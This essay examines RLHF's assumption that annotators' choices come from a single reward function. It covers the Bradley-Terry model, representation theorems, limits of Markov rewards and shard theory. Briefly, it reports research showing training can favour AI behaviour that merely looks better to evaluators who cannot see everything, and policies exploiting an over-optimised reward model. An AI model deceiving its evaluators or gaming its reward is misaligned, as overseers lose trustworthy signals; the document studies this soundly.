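# The assumption in RLHF that human preferences come from a single reward function

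## How RLHF turns comparisons into a reward function

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their outputs. Usually a person sees two outputs and picks the better one. AI companies have used the method, or close variants of it, on ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama and Claude. It suits tasks where people can recognise good work more easily than they can define it. For example, most readers can tell which of two answers is more helpful, even though nobody has a formula for helpfulness.

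RLHF theory assumes that the people comparing outputs have a reward function, a rule that gives each output one number for how good it is, and that their choices come from this function. Researchers call the function implicit because people cannot state it, and they use the comparisons to infer it. Critics doubt that such a function exists. They think people choose by learned rules of thumb, by following instructions from the company that pays them, or by weighing values that cannot be measured on a single scale.

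### From two outputs to a trained model

RLHF learns a reward function from a large set of comparisons. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, which two chatbots wrote from the same prompt, and asks which is better. An annotator, who is usually paid, answers many such questions. Each answer adds one record to the data, containing the two outputs and the annotator's choice.

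Developers then train a reward model on these records. This is a neural network that takes in an output, together with the prompt that led to it, and returns a number. Its job is to give higher numbers to the outputs that annotators chose. Once it predicts the choices well, the developers use it to train the system they care about, which reinforcement learning researchers call the policy. The policy produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the policy's original behaviour. (A later variant, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on the comparisons themselves.)

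Using a reward model saves human time. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and players of Atari video games. Such systems may need thousands of hours of practice, which is more than people could watch. With a reward model, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment, and the runs with real annotators took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human work. But the reward model then scores many outputs that no annotator saw, and it can do this properly only if the annotators' choices follow some pattern that carries over from one pair to the next.

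The usual pattern is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, published in 1952. Write r(A) for the reward of output A. The model sets the chance that an annotator prefers A to B at

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If A and B have equal rewards, the annotator picks either with probability 0.5. If A's reward is higher by 1, the annotator picks A with probability 0.73, which rises to 0.88 for a difference of 2 and 0.95 for a difference of 3. The annotator therefore makes mistakes, mostly when the rewards are close. AI researchers also call this assumption Boltzmann rationality, and they often multiply the difference in rewards by a constant β, which sets how reliably the annotator picks the better output. At β = 0 the choices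 are random, and as β grows the annotator gets closer to always picking the better output. The examples below use β = 1.

To fit the reward model, developers adjust it until its predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. For a single comparison the mismatch, or loss, is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose the reward model scores response A one point above response B. It then gives a probability of 0.73 that the annotator will choose A. The loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total loss over all comparisons. This is logistic regression with a neural network computing the scores. The procedure produces scores from any set of labels, even labels chosen by coin flips, so the existence of a trained reward model is not evidence that the annotators had a reward function.

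### Working back from choices to rewards

Researchers have a better reason to think that the scores could reflect something in the annotator, and it takes the form of a short argument about unlimited data. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give it as background and credit the result to Joar Skalse and colleagues. Suppose the Bradley-Terry model is true and annotators compare every pair again and again. The share of choices that go to A over B then settles at the true probability. The logistic function never gives the same probability for two different inputs, so one can run it backwards:

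r(A) − r(B) = log( P(A over B) / (1 − P(A over B)) ).

Say annotators prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 88% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a reward difference of about 1 between A and B, and about 2 between B and C. If C's reward is set to 0, B's is about 2 and A's is about 3. The rewards would predict the same preferences if 100 were added to all three, so comparisons can't determine their absolute values. Adding the same amount to every output's reward also doesn't change which policy is best.

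When a system acts over many steps, annotators compare whole sequences of events. Their choices determine the total reward of each sequence, called the return, but several ways of dividing that total among the steps may fit those choices equally well. The best policy depends only on the return, so Lang and colleagues conclude that the comparisons still determine the best policy. A chatbot's whole response usually counts as one step, so the reward and return are the same number.

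Nobody has yet compared A with C, but the model predicts that their rewards differ by about 3, so annotators should prefer A about 95% of the time. If they preferred it only 60% of the time, that rate alone would imply a difference of about 0.4. No three rewards can produce 0.73, 0.88 and 0.60 together, so the data would contradict the model.

If the data contain the same number of comparisons for each pair, the best-fitting rewards predict preference rates of about 0.56, 0.71 and 0.77. Each is off by about 17 percentage points but still favours the output that most annotators preferred, so a developer might never notice the errors.

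### Four claims inside one assumption

Such a contradiction refutes different claims depending on what "preferences come from a reward function" means. The phrase can mean at least four things, which writers on RLHF do not always distinguish.

- *Cause*: something in the annotator's mind works out a reward for each output, and the choice follows from comparing the two.
- *Representation*: some function reproduces the annotator's choices as if it had caused them, whatever actually goes on in the annotator's mind.
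- *Logistic noise*: the annotator's errors follow the logistic curve, so that the probability of a choice depends on the difference in rewards and on nothing else.
- *Sharing*: one function serves for all the annotators.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticises RLHF and related methods for assuming representation, that human preferences are "well-modeled by a reward or utility function". Economists usually assume only this too, and theorems in decision theory guarantee such a function for any preferences that meet certain consistency conditions. The argument that RLHF can recover the reward function from comparisons also assumes logistic noise and, when the data pool many annotators, as they nearly always do, that the annotators share one reward function.

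The observed 0.60 therefore shows that representation, logistic noise and sharing cannot all hold. It does not show which of them fails.

Replacing the logistic curve with another model of the noise will not help, as long as a larger difference in rewards still means a higher probability. A leads C by more than B does, so A should beat C at least as often as B does, which is 88% of the time. The noise would have to depend on the pair itself, not just on the difference in rewards. Perhaps A and C are so different in kind that annotators struggle to compare them and partly guess. If so, a reward function can still represent the preferences in a weaker sense, because the ranking A, B, C matches the majority choice in all three pairs. That ranking would fail only if A beat C less than 50% of the time.

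The contradiction could also arise because annotators don't share a single reward function. Suppose 100 annotators never make a mistake, and 61 of them rank the outputs A, B, C, while 27 rank them B, C, A and 12 rank them C, A, B. Then 73 prefer A to B, 88 prefer B to C, and 61 prefer A to C. Each annotator is consistent and could have their own reward function, yet the pooled figures are almost exactly the ones that contradicted the model. (Given the first two figures, no mixture of consistent rankings can push the third below 61, but telling 60% from 61% would take thousands of comparisons.) Pooled data therefore can't show whether individual people lack a reward function. To find out, a researcher has to put the same pairs to the same person.

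Cause is the hardest of the four to test this way. An annotator might compute a reward for each output and then misread one of them, so the choices would be a poor guide to a reward function that does exist. A perfect fit would also prove little. Someone who usually picks the longer answer, but picks the shorter one more often when the lengths are close, could fit the Bradley-Terry model very well without considering how good the answers are.

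### How Christiano and colleagues stated the assumption

Christiano and colleagues (2017) define preferences as "generated by" a reward function if the human always prefers the clip with the larger total reward. If a reward function generates the preferences, they write, the trained system should score highly on that function, which one can measure. They add that sometimes no such function is available, and that these are the cases where their method would be useful in practice. In those cases, they say, one can only watch the system and judge how well it does what the person wanted.

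"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" describes the reward model more as a representation of preferences than as their cause. In the paper, a reward estimate can serve as a predictor of preferences "if we view [it] as a latent factor explaining the human's judgments" and assume the Bradley-Terry form. In statistics, a latent factor is an unobserved quantity that a model includes to explain observed data. The paper compares reward estimates to the Elo ratings of chess players. The gap between two ratings predicts who will win, but a rating is a summary of results and isn't assumed to exist inside the player.

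"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" modifies the logistic curve by assuming a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, because people make some errors however obvious the better clip is. Preference rates of 73% and 88% then imply reward differences of about 1.1 and 2.5 instead of 1 and 2, and the predicted rate for A over C falls from 95% to about 93%. The same choices yield different rewards under different assumptions about error, so the accuracy of the rewards depends on the accuracy of those assumptions.

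Annotators in these experiments watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and took three to five seconds on average to answer. They could also call a tie, which counted as an even split in the fitting, or say that they could not compare the clips, which excluded the pair from the data. This exclusion matters for the assumption because a reward function ranks every pair of outputs, but the reward model was not trained on the pairs that people declined to rank.

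On simulated robot tasks, 700 human comparisons brought the system close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Human feedback was 50% to 100% as efficient as artificial feedback, which the researchers generated from the task's true reward function and which therefore fit the single-reward assumption by construction. On most of the Atari games, human feedback did about as well as artificial feedback or slightly worse. Christiano and colleagues list inconsistency between contractors among the possible reasons, which is a mild sign that the contractors may not have shared one reward function.

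This success supports the assumption less than it first appears to, because the contractors were following written instructions rather than preferences they already had about simulated robots. For a one-legged robot called Hopper, the instructions made movement to the right the first priority, and if two clips were "roughly tied" on that, the contractor was to choose the one in which the robot's centre was higher. For a four-legged robot called Ant, the instructions told contractors to favour clips where it stood upright, and the human feedback then did better than the artificial feedback. In these cases, much of whatever function the reward model recovered came from the instructions.

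The Hopper rule can also produce circular preferences, perhaps unintentionally. Suppose "roughly tied" means within 10 centimetres, and three clips show the robot moving 10, 18 and 26 centimetres, with its centre highest in the 10-centimetre clip and lowest in the 26-centimetre one. The 10-centimetre clip beats the 18-centimetre clip on height, because the two are roughly tied on distance. The 18-centimetre clip beats the 26-centimetre clip for the same reason. But the 26-centimetre clip beats the 10-centimetre clip on distance. No reward function can represent these circular preferences, even though the rule is sensible and a careful contractor could arrive at them by following it exactly. Close cases like these were probably too few to spoil the training.

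### Lang's list and his objection

Leon Lang, the first author of *When Your AIs Deceive You*, set out the conceptual assumptions of RLHF in a 2024 blog post about that paper. If all of them held, he argues, training would learn what people want. He lists five:

1. Human preferences come from a reward function.
2. Different evaluators use the same reward function.
3. Evaluators are Boltzmann rational.
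4. Evaluators are competent to judge what the AI system has done.
5. Evaluators observe everything relevant that happened.

The last two concern what an evaluator knows and can see, and they could fail even if the evaluator has a perfectly good reward function. The others overlap with the four claims above, except that Lang's "come from" could mean either that the reward function causes the preferences or that it represents them.

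He calls the assumption of a reward function a strong one. People's preferences, he writes, are guided by "complex learned heuristics and computations, and instructions from AI companies", and he sees no reason in advance to think an implicit reward function is involved. He spends only two sentences on the objection and links to another paper. It applies most directly to what causes people's choices. If a contractor chooses by a rule of thumb or a rulebook, the rule explains the choice, and a reward function adds nothing to the explanation. A reward function might still describe the choices, since it can reproduce those made by some rules of thumb, such as picking the longer answer, though not those made by others, such as the Hopper rule. So the objection removes a reason to expect a reward function, but experiments are needed to find out whether people choose as if they had one.

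Elsewhere in his list, Lang cites company instructions in support of the assumption that evaluators share a reward function. He thinks the assumption is "somewhat reasonable" because companies probably train evaluators to judge alike, for instance by asking them to follow a model specification, a written statement of how the company's model should behave. His two remarks about company instructions are compatible, but together they change what RLHF would be recovering. The more closely annotators follow the document, the stronger the case for a single function, but the weaker the case that it expresses their own preferences. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators: they may extend the designers' own judgments, supply independent evidence, or have authority in their own right. A function that belongs to the company would be the right one to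 find only if the annotators' role is to extend the designers' judgments.

Lang kept the assumption in his technical work despite his doubts. His paper with Foote and colleagues posits a single human evaluator with a fixed reward function, and defends this choice by pointing to cases where a constitution or a model specification guides the evaluator. It also assumes Boltzmann rationality, which it calls false in practice but defends as optimistic, so real problems should be at least as bad as the ones in the paper. The paper relaxes only the assumption of full observation, and shows that training can then favour behaviour that looks better than it is. Changing one assumption at a time is a sound way to find out what each one does, but because the paper's results assume a single fixed reward function, they cannot count as evidence for that assumption.

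*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) loosens the assumption slightly. It no longer requires the value of a whole sequence to be the sum of the rewards for its steps, so it allows for people who also care about how the steps fit together. It also allows that people may lack full access to what they value. But it still assumes that each person has an "implicit return function" that gives each sequence one number, and the task is still to infer that function.

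Lambert writes in passing in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that human preferences "cannot be captured in a clear reward function". He infers from this only that researchers will likely invent many more ways to collect and use preference data.

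## The case for assuming a reward function

People who defend the assumption argue that anyone whose choices are consistent enough chooses as if they were scoring the options with a single formula, which economists and mathematicians proved decades before RLHF. They rarely claim that annotators actually have such a formula in mind. They can add that reinforcement learning works with goals in this form, and that people often prefer the outputs of systems trained this way.

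### Turning a ranking into numbers

Suppose a person can compare any two outputs from a finite set, calling one better or the two equally good. Suppose also that their ranking is transitive, so that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. A reward function for this person can score each output by counting how many outputs in the set it is at least as good as, including itself. If there are four outputs and the middle two tie, the scores are 4, 3, 3 and 1.

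A better output always gets a higher number. By transitivity, its count includes every output that the worse one equals or beats, and it also includes the better output itself, which the worse one's count does not. The construction fails only when the person cannot compare some pairs or when the preferences are circular, as they were under the Hopper rule.

Economists often start from choices instead of rankings, because they can observe choices. Lecture notes from Columbia University prove that a person's choices meet two consistency conditions if and only if they maximise a utility function, the economists' name for a function of this kind. The first condition is that someone who picks an option from a menu would still pick it if other options were removed. The second is that if they are willing to pick either of two options, adding more options to the menu never leaves them willing to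 pick only one of the two.

So far, the numbers represent only the order of the answers, but training also depends on the gaps between the numbers. A chatbot may answer the same prompt differently each time, so a policy is in effect a gamble over outputs, and reinforcement learning ranks policies by their average reward. With the numbers above, a policy that always gives a middling answer scores 3, while one that gives the best and worst answers equally often scores 2.5. If the best answer's number were 10 instead of 4, the order of the answers would be the same, but the second policy would score 5.5 and rank higher than the first.

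John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1947 when averages like these mean something. Their theorem covers people who compare gambles as well as certain outcomes, and it has four conditions, or axioms. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, illustrate them with an apple, a banana and some chocolate:

- *Completeness*: for any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
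- *Transitivity*: the person's preferences between gambles never run in a circle.
- *Independence*: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers "apple on heads, chocolate on tails" to "banana on heads, chocolate on tails", however biased the coin.
- *Continuity*: if someone likes the apple best and the chocolate least, then some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good to them as the banana.

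A person ranks gambles by the average of some utility function if and only if their preferences meet all four axioms. A person's choices between gambles also show how far apart the options are in utility. For example, if chocolate has a utility of 0 and an apple has a utility of 1, someone who is indifferent between a banana and a gamble with a 70% chance of an apple and a 30% chance of chocolate gives the banana a utility of 0.7. Only the zero point and the unit of the scale are arbitrary.

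Reinforcement learning should average numbers of this kind. In RLHF, however, annotators compare single outputs, not gambles, and the reward model infers the distances between outputs from how often annotators choose each one. In the earlier example, A, B and C had rewards of about 3, 2 and 0, so by those rewards a policy that gives A two-thirds of the time and C otherwise is as good as one that always gives B. But if C contains a dangerous error that some annotators miss, a careful person might refuse the gamble unless A came up 99% of the time. The theorem shows that a consistent person has a utility function that suits averaging, but not that the Bradley-Terry model finds it. The case for RLHF therefore also needs the assumption that the model's reward scale agrees with the person's utility scale.

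### Where the Bradley-Terry formula comes from

The logistic curve has a separate justification in the choice axiom that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 for people whose choices vary from one occasion to the next. Under this axiom, the odds of picking A rather than B do not depend on what else is available. If someone is twice as likely to pick A as B when offered only those two, the ratio stays the same when eight other options are added.

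The Bradley-Terry model follows in a few steps. Let v(A) be the chance that the person picks A from the full set of outputs, and assume that no output has a chance of zero. By the axiom, the odds are the same when the person sees only A and B:

P(A over B) / P(B over A) = v(A) / v(B).

The two probabilities on the left add up to 1, so

P(A over B) = v(A) / (v(A) + v(B)).

Now define the reward r(A) as the logarithm of v(A). Then v(A) = exp(r(A)), and dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r(A)) gives

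P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)).

So Luce's axiom implies both a reward function and the logistic noise. This makes the formula less arbitrary than it looks, but the axiom is a strong assumption. For example, it requires the odds of A over C to equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C.

Multiplying odds gives strange results when two outputs are nearly identical. Suppose annotators split evenly between a formal answer and a friendly answer that contains a typo. Someone corrects the typo, and 99% of annotators prefer the corrected version to the one with the typo. The model predicts that 99% will also prefer the corrected friendly answer to the formal one. But the typo probably mattered little to people choosing between the two styles, so the figure might be closer to 52%. These annotators could still have a sensible ranking, with the corrected answer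 on top and the other two tied, but they would break Luce's axiom because people can reliably spot a small improvement without caring much about it.

### Choosing as if

People don't have to calculate utilities for any of these results to hold. According to the article *Decision Theory*, rational people "merely act as if" they maximise expected utility and need not have the concept. Economists often compare them to an expert billiards player, whose shots fit the equations of mechanics even though the player never solves them.

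The as-if defence is the main reply to Lang's objection. Even if people's choices result from heuristics and company instructions, RLHF requires only that a reward function can represent those choices, which it can as long as they are consistent. Some defenders also cite brain activity that tracks how much people value things, but the as-if defence does not rely on this evidence.

Someone who defends the assumption this way can also hold that an annotator really prefers one poem to another, and treat the reward function as a convenient record of many such preferences. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed to set aside the mental side of preference and work with choices alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely not followed him, and a psychological reading of preferences now seems to dominate in economics and psychology.

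Philosophers disagree about how much such a record reveals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* explain that the utilities a theorem derives from someone's preferences need not match what the person desires, and that a different formula might fit both the preferences and the person's psychology better. The encyclopedia still favours reading the utilities as real desires, on the ground that this best explains the preferences. Meacham and Weisberg argue in *Rejecting Representationalism* that representation theorems can neither establish what utilities are nor justify the rule that people should maximise their expected utility.

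The argument from the best explanation is weaker for annotators than for most people, because a company's rulebook may explain their choices at least as well as their desires do. The as-if defence avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what explains their choices. But that also means it gives no reason to think a high reward is good for the annotator or anyone else.

Anyone using the as-if defence must also specify in advance what counts as the same output, or the defence can't be tested. If answer A on the left of the screen counts as a different output from answer A on the right, then someone who always picks the left-hand answer is consistent. With enough distinctions of this kind, a reward function can reproduce any set of choices. Ordinary reward models settle what counts as the same output by taking in only the prompt and the response, so they cannot represent an effect of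 screen position or of the annotator's mood.

Training also relies on the reward model to score outputs that nobody has compared, and it may score them wrongly. Suppose an annotator always picks the longer of two answers, and all the answers are between 50 and 300 words long. A function that rewards length reproduces every choice, but it also gives a higher score to a 10,000-word answer, which the annotator might hate. The as-if defence guarantees that some function fits the choices people make, but a function fitted to only some of those choices may not fit the rest.

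### The reward hypothesis

Reinforcement learning researchers have their own version of the assumption, which applies to goals in general. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. If he is right, a reward function can express whatever people want from an AI system.

Bowling and colleagues worked out what goals must be like for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between gambles over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. If these preferences meet the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, then every history has a utility, u. The reward for a new step is simply the amount that it adds:

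reward for a step = u(history including the step) − u(history before the step).

These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, so the hypothesis follows from the four axioms alone. But the reward for a step may depend on everything that came before it. Most reinforcement learning uses a simpler Markov reward, which depends only on the current step. Bowling and colleagues show that preferences can be expressed with a Markov reward only if they also meet a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference.

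Under the fifth axiom, putting the same step before two different futures may shrink the difference in value between them by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, which can depend only on the step and not on the futures. For example, a person might have an equal chance of going to a wonderful concert or a dull lecture, one of which will start with a ten-minute wait. If γ is 1, the axiom requires that the person not mind which one has the wait, even though they would much rather be at the concert.

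Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had already proved that some tasks have no Markov reward. In one of their examples, a system can go left or right in each of two states, and the task is to take a different action in each. Suppose the system passes through both states whatever it does, and that left and right earn a and b in the first state, and c and d in the second. The two acceptable policies are left then right, which earns a + d, and right then left, which earns b + c. The unacceptable ones earn a + c and b + d. Each pair of totals adds up to a + b + c + d, so if the acceptable policies both earn the maximum, the unacceptable ones must too. No choice of four rewards can therefore make the acceptable policies the only best ones.

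The problem goes away if the reward can depend on what the system did in the first state, because the reward can then be 1 for an action that differs from the previous one and 0 otherwise. So the example counts against rewards for single steps but not against reward functions in general. Tasks like this one aren't rare, at least in small artificial settings. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no Markov reward. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them.

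*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) goes beyond counterexamples and gives exact conditions for three classes of task, including multi-objective and risk-sensitive tasks.

These limits matter less for a chatbot than for a robot, because a chatbot's reward model scores the whole response at once and can reward any pattern in it. In the robot experiments by Christiano and colleagues, the reward model scored each step and added up the scores. It could not have represented a preference for robots that keep moving in the same direction unless the robot's observations recorded the earlier direction. Systems that carry out long tasks may face the same problem if their reward models score one action at a time.

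Some goals can't be expressed by a reward function, even when the reward can depend on the whole history. Bowling and colleagues show that a limit on an average can violate the independence axiom. Suppose a developer wants the most helpful chatbot that gives harmful answers less than 1% of the time. Policy A gives them 0.5% of the time. Policy B is more helpful but gives them 1.5% of the time, so the developer prefers A. Now combine each policy half and half with a third policy that never gives harmful answers. The rates fall to 0.25% and 0.75%, both within the limit, so the developer prefers the combination that contains B. The independence axiom rules out this reversal, so no reward function expresses the goal. A developer could instead subtract a penalty for each harmful answer, but that changes the goal, because enough extra helpfulness could outweigh any amount of harm.

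Bowling and colleagues also consider the psychological evidence that people violate the axioms. They reply that stating a goal is different from behaving well in pursuit of it, and that their result concerns goals that people can express rationally. This defends the reward hypothesis, but it is a weaker defence of RLHF, because RLHF infers the goal from behaviour. Psychologists found many violations of the axioms by asking people which of two options they would choose. RLHF collects the same kind of data, so the evidence is relevant even if, as a defender could argue, picking the better of two outputs is a way of stating a goal.

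### Learning to summarise

RLHF also has practical results in its favour. An early and influential example is OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. It used 123,169 posts whose writers had included their own short summaries. Paid annotators read posts and picked the better of two summaries, producing 64,832 comparisons. The researchers then trained a reward model and a policy in the usual way.

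Annotators then compared the policies' summaries with those written by the posts' authors. They preferred the summaries of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters 61% of the time. A model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate the authors' summaries was preferred 43% of the time. Part of the gain came from the trained models writing longer summaries. Adjusting for length lowered their scores by about 5 percentage points, but a trained model with 6.7 billion parameters was still preferred about 65% of the time.

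The reward model seems to have learned more than a preference for length. Stiennon and colleagues asked annotators to improve summaries with the smallest possible edits. Other people preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time, and the larger reward model gave it the higher score 82.8% of the time. When a summary swapped the roles of the people in the story, the model scored the correct version higher 97.2% of the time. But the model was biased towards longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary by making it shorter, people still preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher 62.6% of the time.

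Stiennon and colleagues also tested the effect of optimizing too strongly against a reward model by training a series of policies against an earlier version, with progressively weaker penalties for drifting from the starting policy. Annotators liked the summaries more at first and then less, until higher predicted scores went with worse summaries. The researchers attributed this to the reward model's limited capacity and the small, narrow set of comparisons it was trained on. On that account, the annotators could have had a reward function all along, which the model approximated poorly outside the range of its data. But the decline would look much the same if they had no such function.

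### What accurate prediction can show

On news articles, which it had not been trained on, the larger reward model agreed with annotators' choices 66.5% of the time, about as often as two annotators agreed with each other (66.9%). *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) cites papers from 2020 to 2022 and puts agreement between people and reward models at roughly 60% to 75%. Those figures do not measure current reward models.

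A model that predicts choices as well as another person does may still not have found the function behind them. Suppose people's choices ran in a circle within every group of three summaries, so that A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. Any model that gives each summary one score would have to get one of the three pairs wrong, but it could get the other two right, for an accuracy of 67%. Nobody thinks that preferences between summaries are that circular, but an accuracy of 66.5% doesn't rule it out.

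A reward model that agrees with annotators as often as they agree with each other may still fall short of the best possible accuracy. Suppose annotators share one ranking and make independent errors. If every pair is equally hard, an agreement rate of 66.9% means that each annotator picks the better summary about 79% of the time, and a perfect reward model would agree with each annotator about 79% of the time too. If instead about a third of the pairs are obvious and the rest are coin flips, a perfect model would agree with them only 67% of the time. So we can't tell from the two agreement rates whether the reward model was close to perfect or about 12 points short.

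Higher accuracy would rule out more possibilities, including choices as circular as these. It would be good evidence that one score per output captures most of what determines the choices in the test set, but it would not show what produces those choices. A more direct test is to train a second model that takes both outputs as input together and can predict circular preferences. If it predicts new choices better than a model that scores each output separately, the single score misses something that affects the choices.

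Developers now compare reward models on public benchmarks such as RewardBench. In his lecture, Lambert calls accuracy on such benchmarks "a proxy for a proxy" because developers care about the trained policy, and a reward model that predicts preferences better does not always produce a better policy. Even a perfect score would be evidence for a single reward function only on the benchmark's pairs, whose labels may come from a narrower set of prompts and people than those involved in training.

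### Costs, rewards and preferences

Lambert and colleagues object to how RLHF combines ideas from different fields. Control engineers minimise costs, such as the energy a machine uses, which they can measure and often know how to minimise. The term "reward" comes from the study of animal learning, where rewards shape behaviour. Preferences come from philosophy and economics, where scholars still dispute whether anyone can measure them. RLHF treats costs, rewards and preferences as interchangeable. Lambert notes in *The Nature of Preferences* that the word "value" adds to the confusion, because it means an estimate of future reward in reinforcement learning and a moral principle in discussions of what AI systems should do.

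Lambert and colleagues argue that RLHF borrows methods whose guarantees depend on conditions that preferences don't meet. Reinforcement learning assumes that the same action in the same situation always earns the same reward. But people's preferences drift, even during a labelling session, and vary with how the options appear on screen. Lambert and colleagues grant that, in theory, the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem gives designers "license" to build a reward function, but they doubt that its axioms hold for annotators. Lambert says more bluntly in his lecture that "essentially none" of the conditions hold in RLHF.

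A defender of the as-if view can accept this history and still reject most of the conclusion. If a reward function only has to reproduce choices, it doesn't matter that the word "reward" came from animal psychology. The guarantees of reinforcement learning cover how well an algorithm maximises the reward it receives, but not whether that reward is the right one, in RLHF or elsewhere. During a training run, the reward model is usually a fixed function, so these guarantees apply to it as well as they apply to any large neural network.

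The as-if defence does not work for the axioms, because it depends on them too. But the failures Lambert lists are not equally serious. Preferences with many dimensions can still fit a single utility function, as they do for someone who always trades accuracy against tone at the same rate. If preferences drift, data from different days may mix several functions, but each could still exist at its own time. Framing effects are more serious. If someone's choice between two answers depends on where the answers appear on the screen, a function of the answers alone can only treat that effect as noise. Circular preferences contradict the assumption outright.

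Lambert and colleagues say that measured preferences "may not be transitive" in complex settings, but they do not estimate how often this happens. The frequency matters because a reward function would still be nearly right if there were only a few cycles (A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A) among thousands of comparisons. Developers already accept larger errors than that from their reward models.

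## The case that preferences come from learned heuristics

Part of Lang's objection was that people choose by learned heuristics. A heuristic is a simple decision rule that uses only part of the available information, such as "pick the longer answer". Shard theory, which the AI safety researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, explains how people could acquire many such rules without acquiring a reward function. Psychologists had raised related doubts decades earlier, after asking people about the same options in two ways and often getting contradictory answers.

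### The baby and the juice

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who enjoys juice. As *Shard theory: is it true for humans?* retells it, the baby learns to grab a juice pouch, to move around to find one, and to work out where one might be, because each of these helps it get juice.

The learning starts from an innate circuit in the brain that responds to sugar on the tongue but cannot recognise a juice pouch. When the baby happens to get some juice, the circuit strengthens whatever the baby's brain was doing just before. This includes activity that helped, such as reaching for the pouch, and activity that didn't, such as kicking. Only reaching keeps leading to juice, so over many occasions only reaching becomes a firm habit. The baby ends up with a rule for one context, which is to reach for a pouch when one is in view.

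David Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022), an overview of the theory, describes how such rules become linked. In its example, a baby has learned to reach for red lollipops. If the baby cries and someone brings a lollipop close enough to see, the baby reaches for it, and the sugar then strengthens the crying as well as the reaching. Meanwhile, the brain is learning to predict what it will see and hear. The rules come to use these predictions, so an older child can go looking for juice that is out of sight.

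Pope and Turner call the resulting circuits shards. A shard becomes active in certain contexts and pushes behaviour in a certain direction. They describe human values as "sets of contextually activated heuristics", as opposed to a complicated set of drives that the genes specify. Several shards can be active at once, and Pope and Turner compare their interaction to bidding. The juice-shard supports plans that the person expects to lead to juice, other shards support other plans, and the combined support determines what the person does.

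The podcast AXRP (2023) describes shard theory as a perspective focused on what AI training and human learning within a lifetime have in common. Researchers have tested little of it. Udell writes that the scientific work "is yet to be done" and that the theory will probably fail. He also says it does not explain well why people get better with age at learning from old mistakes, sometimes long after the event and without any new reward or punishment.

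### Rewards that train and rewards that people want

The baby's sugar circuit is a kind of reward function, since it responds more strongly to some events than to others. But according to shard theory, neuroscience has not yet found the implicit reward function that RLHF needs, because people don't necessarily make choices now based on the signal that trained them.

Udell's clearest example is heroin. Most people avoid it even though they know it would activate their reward circuits more than almost anything else, which would be hard to explain if they were trying to maximise the signal from those circuits. In Udell's account, people foresee that the drug would create a powerful new shard and that the things they now care about would suffer. Similarly, someone might turn down a place at a leading law school because they expect the work to make them more selfish.

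*The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, explains friendship as a learned inclination. A friend's smile triggers a reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the idea of telling a joke. The person then becomes inclined to spend time with the friend when they are nearby. Although the smile trained this inclination, the person now wants the friend's company, and would probably refuse a pill that produced the same reward without the friend.

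An annotator's standards could have a similar history. Suppose a teacher praised a pupil for essays with a clear opening sentence. Years later, the pupil has become an annotator, and picks the chatbot answer with the clearer opening. The teacher's praise helped create this preference, but the annotator isn't seeking praise, and no innate circuit can tell which opening is clearer. Similarly, a reward model shapes a chatbot's answers during RLHF, but the developers can delete it after training and the chatbot will answer as before.

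Other researchers link values more closely to reward. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala argues that the standard concept of preference is not enough to define human values. He proposes that values are mental representations that encode the brain's value function, its learned estimate of future reward. Researchers can therefore agree that experience shapes values but disagree about whether the result resembles a single function.

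### When shards add up to a reward function

Shards can produce choices that fit a reward function perfectly. Suppose one shard supports accurate answers and another supports kind ones, and that the amount of support each gives to an answer depends only on the prompt and that answer. The total support for answer A is then

r(A) = support from the accuracy shard + support from the kindness shard.

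If the annotator picks the answer with more total support from the shards, that total is a reward function for their choices. This holds even if the shards are active only in some contexts, as long as the prompt supplies the context. An annotator may care mostly about kindness when the prompt mentions a bereavement and mostly about accuracy when it mentions tax. Ordinary reward models take the prompt as input, so they can represent both.

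If a shard's support for an answer also depends on the answer shown next to it, the shards' total support is no longer a reward function. For example, an annotator might ignore tone until they see a rude answer, then give the polite one extra credit. The last twenty answers they read could also change how much credit they give.

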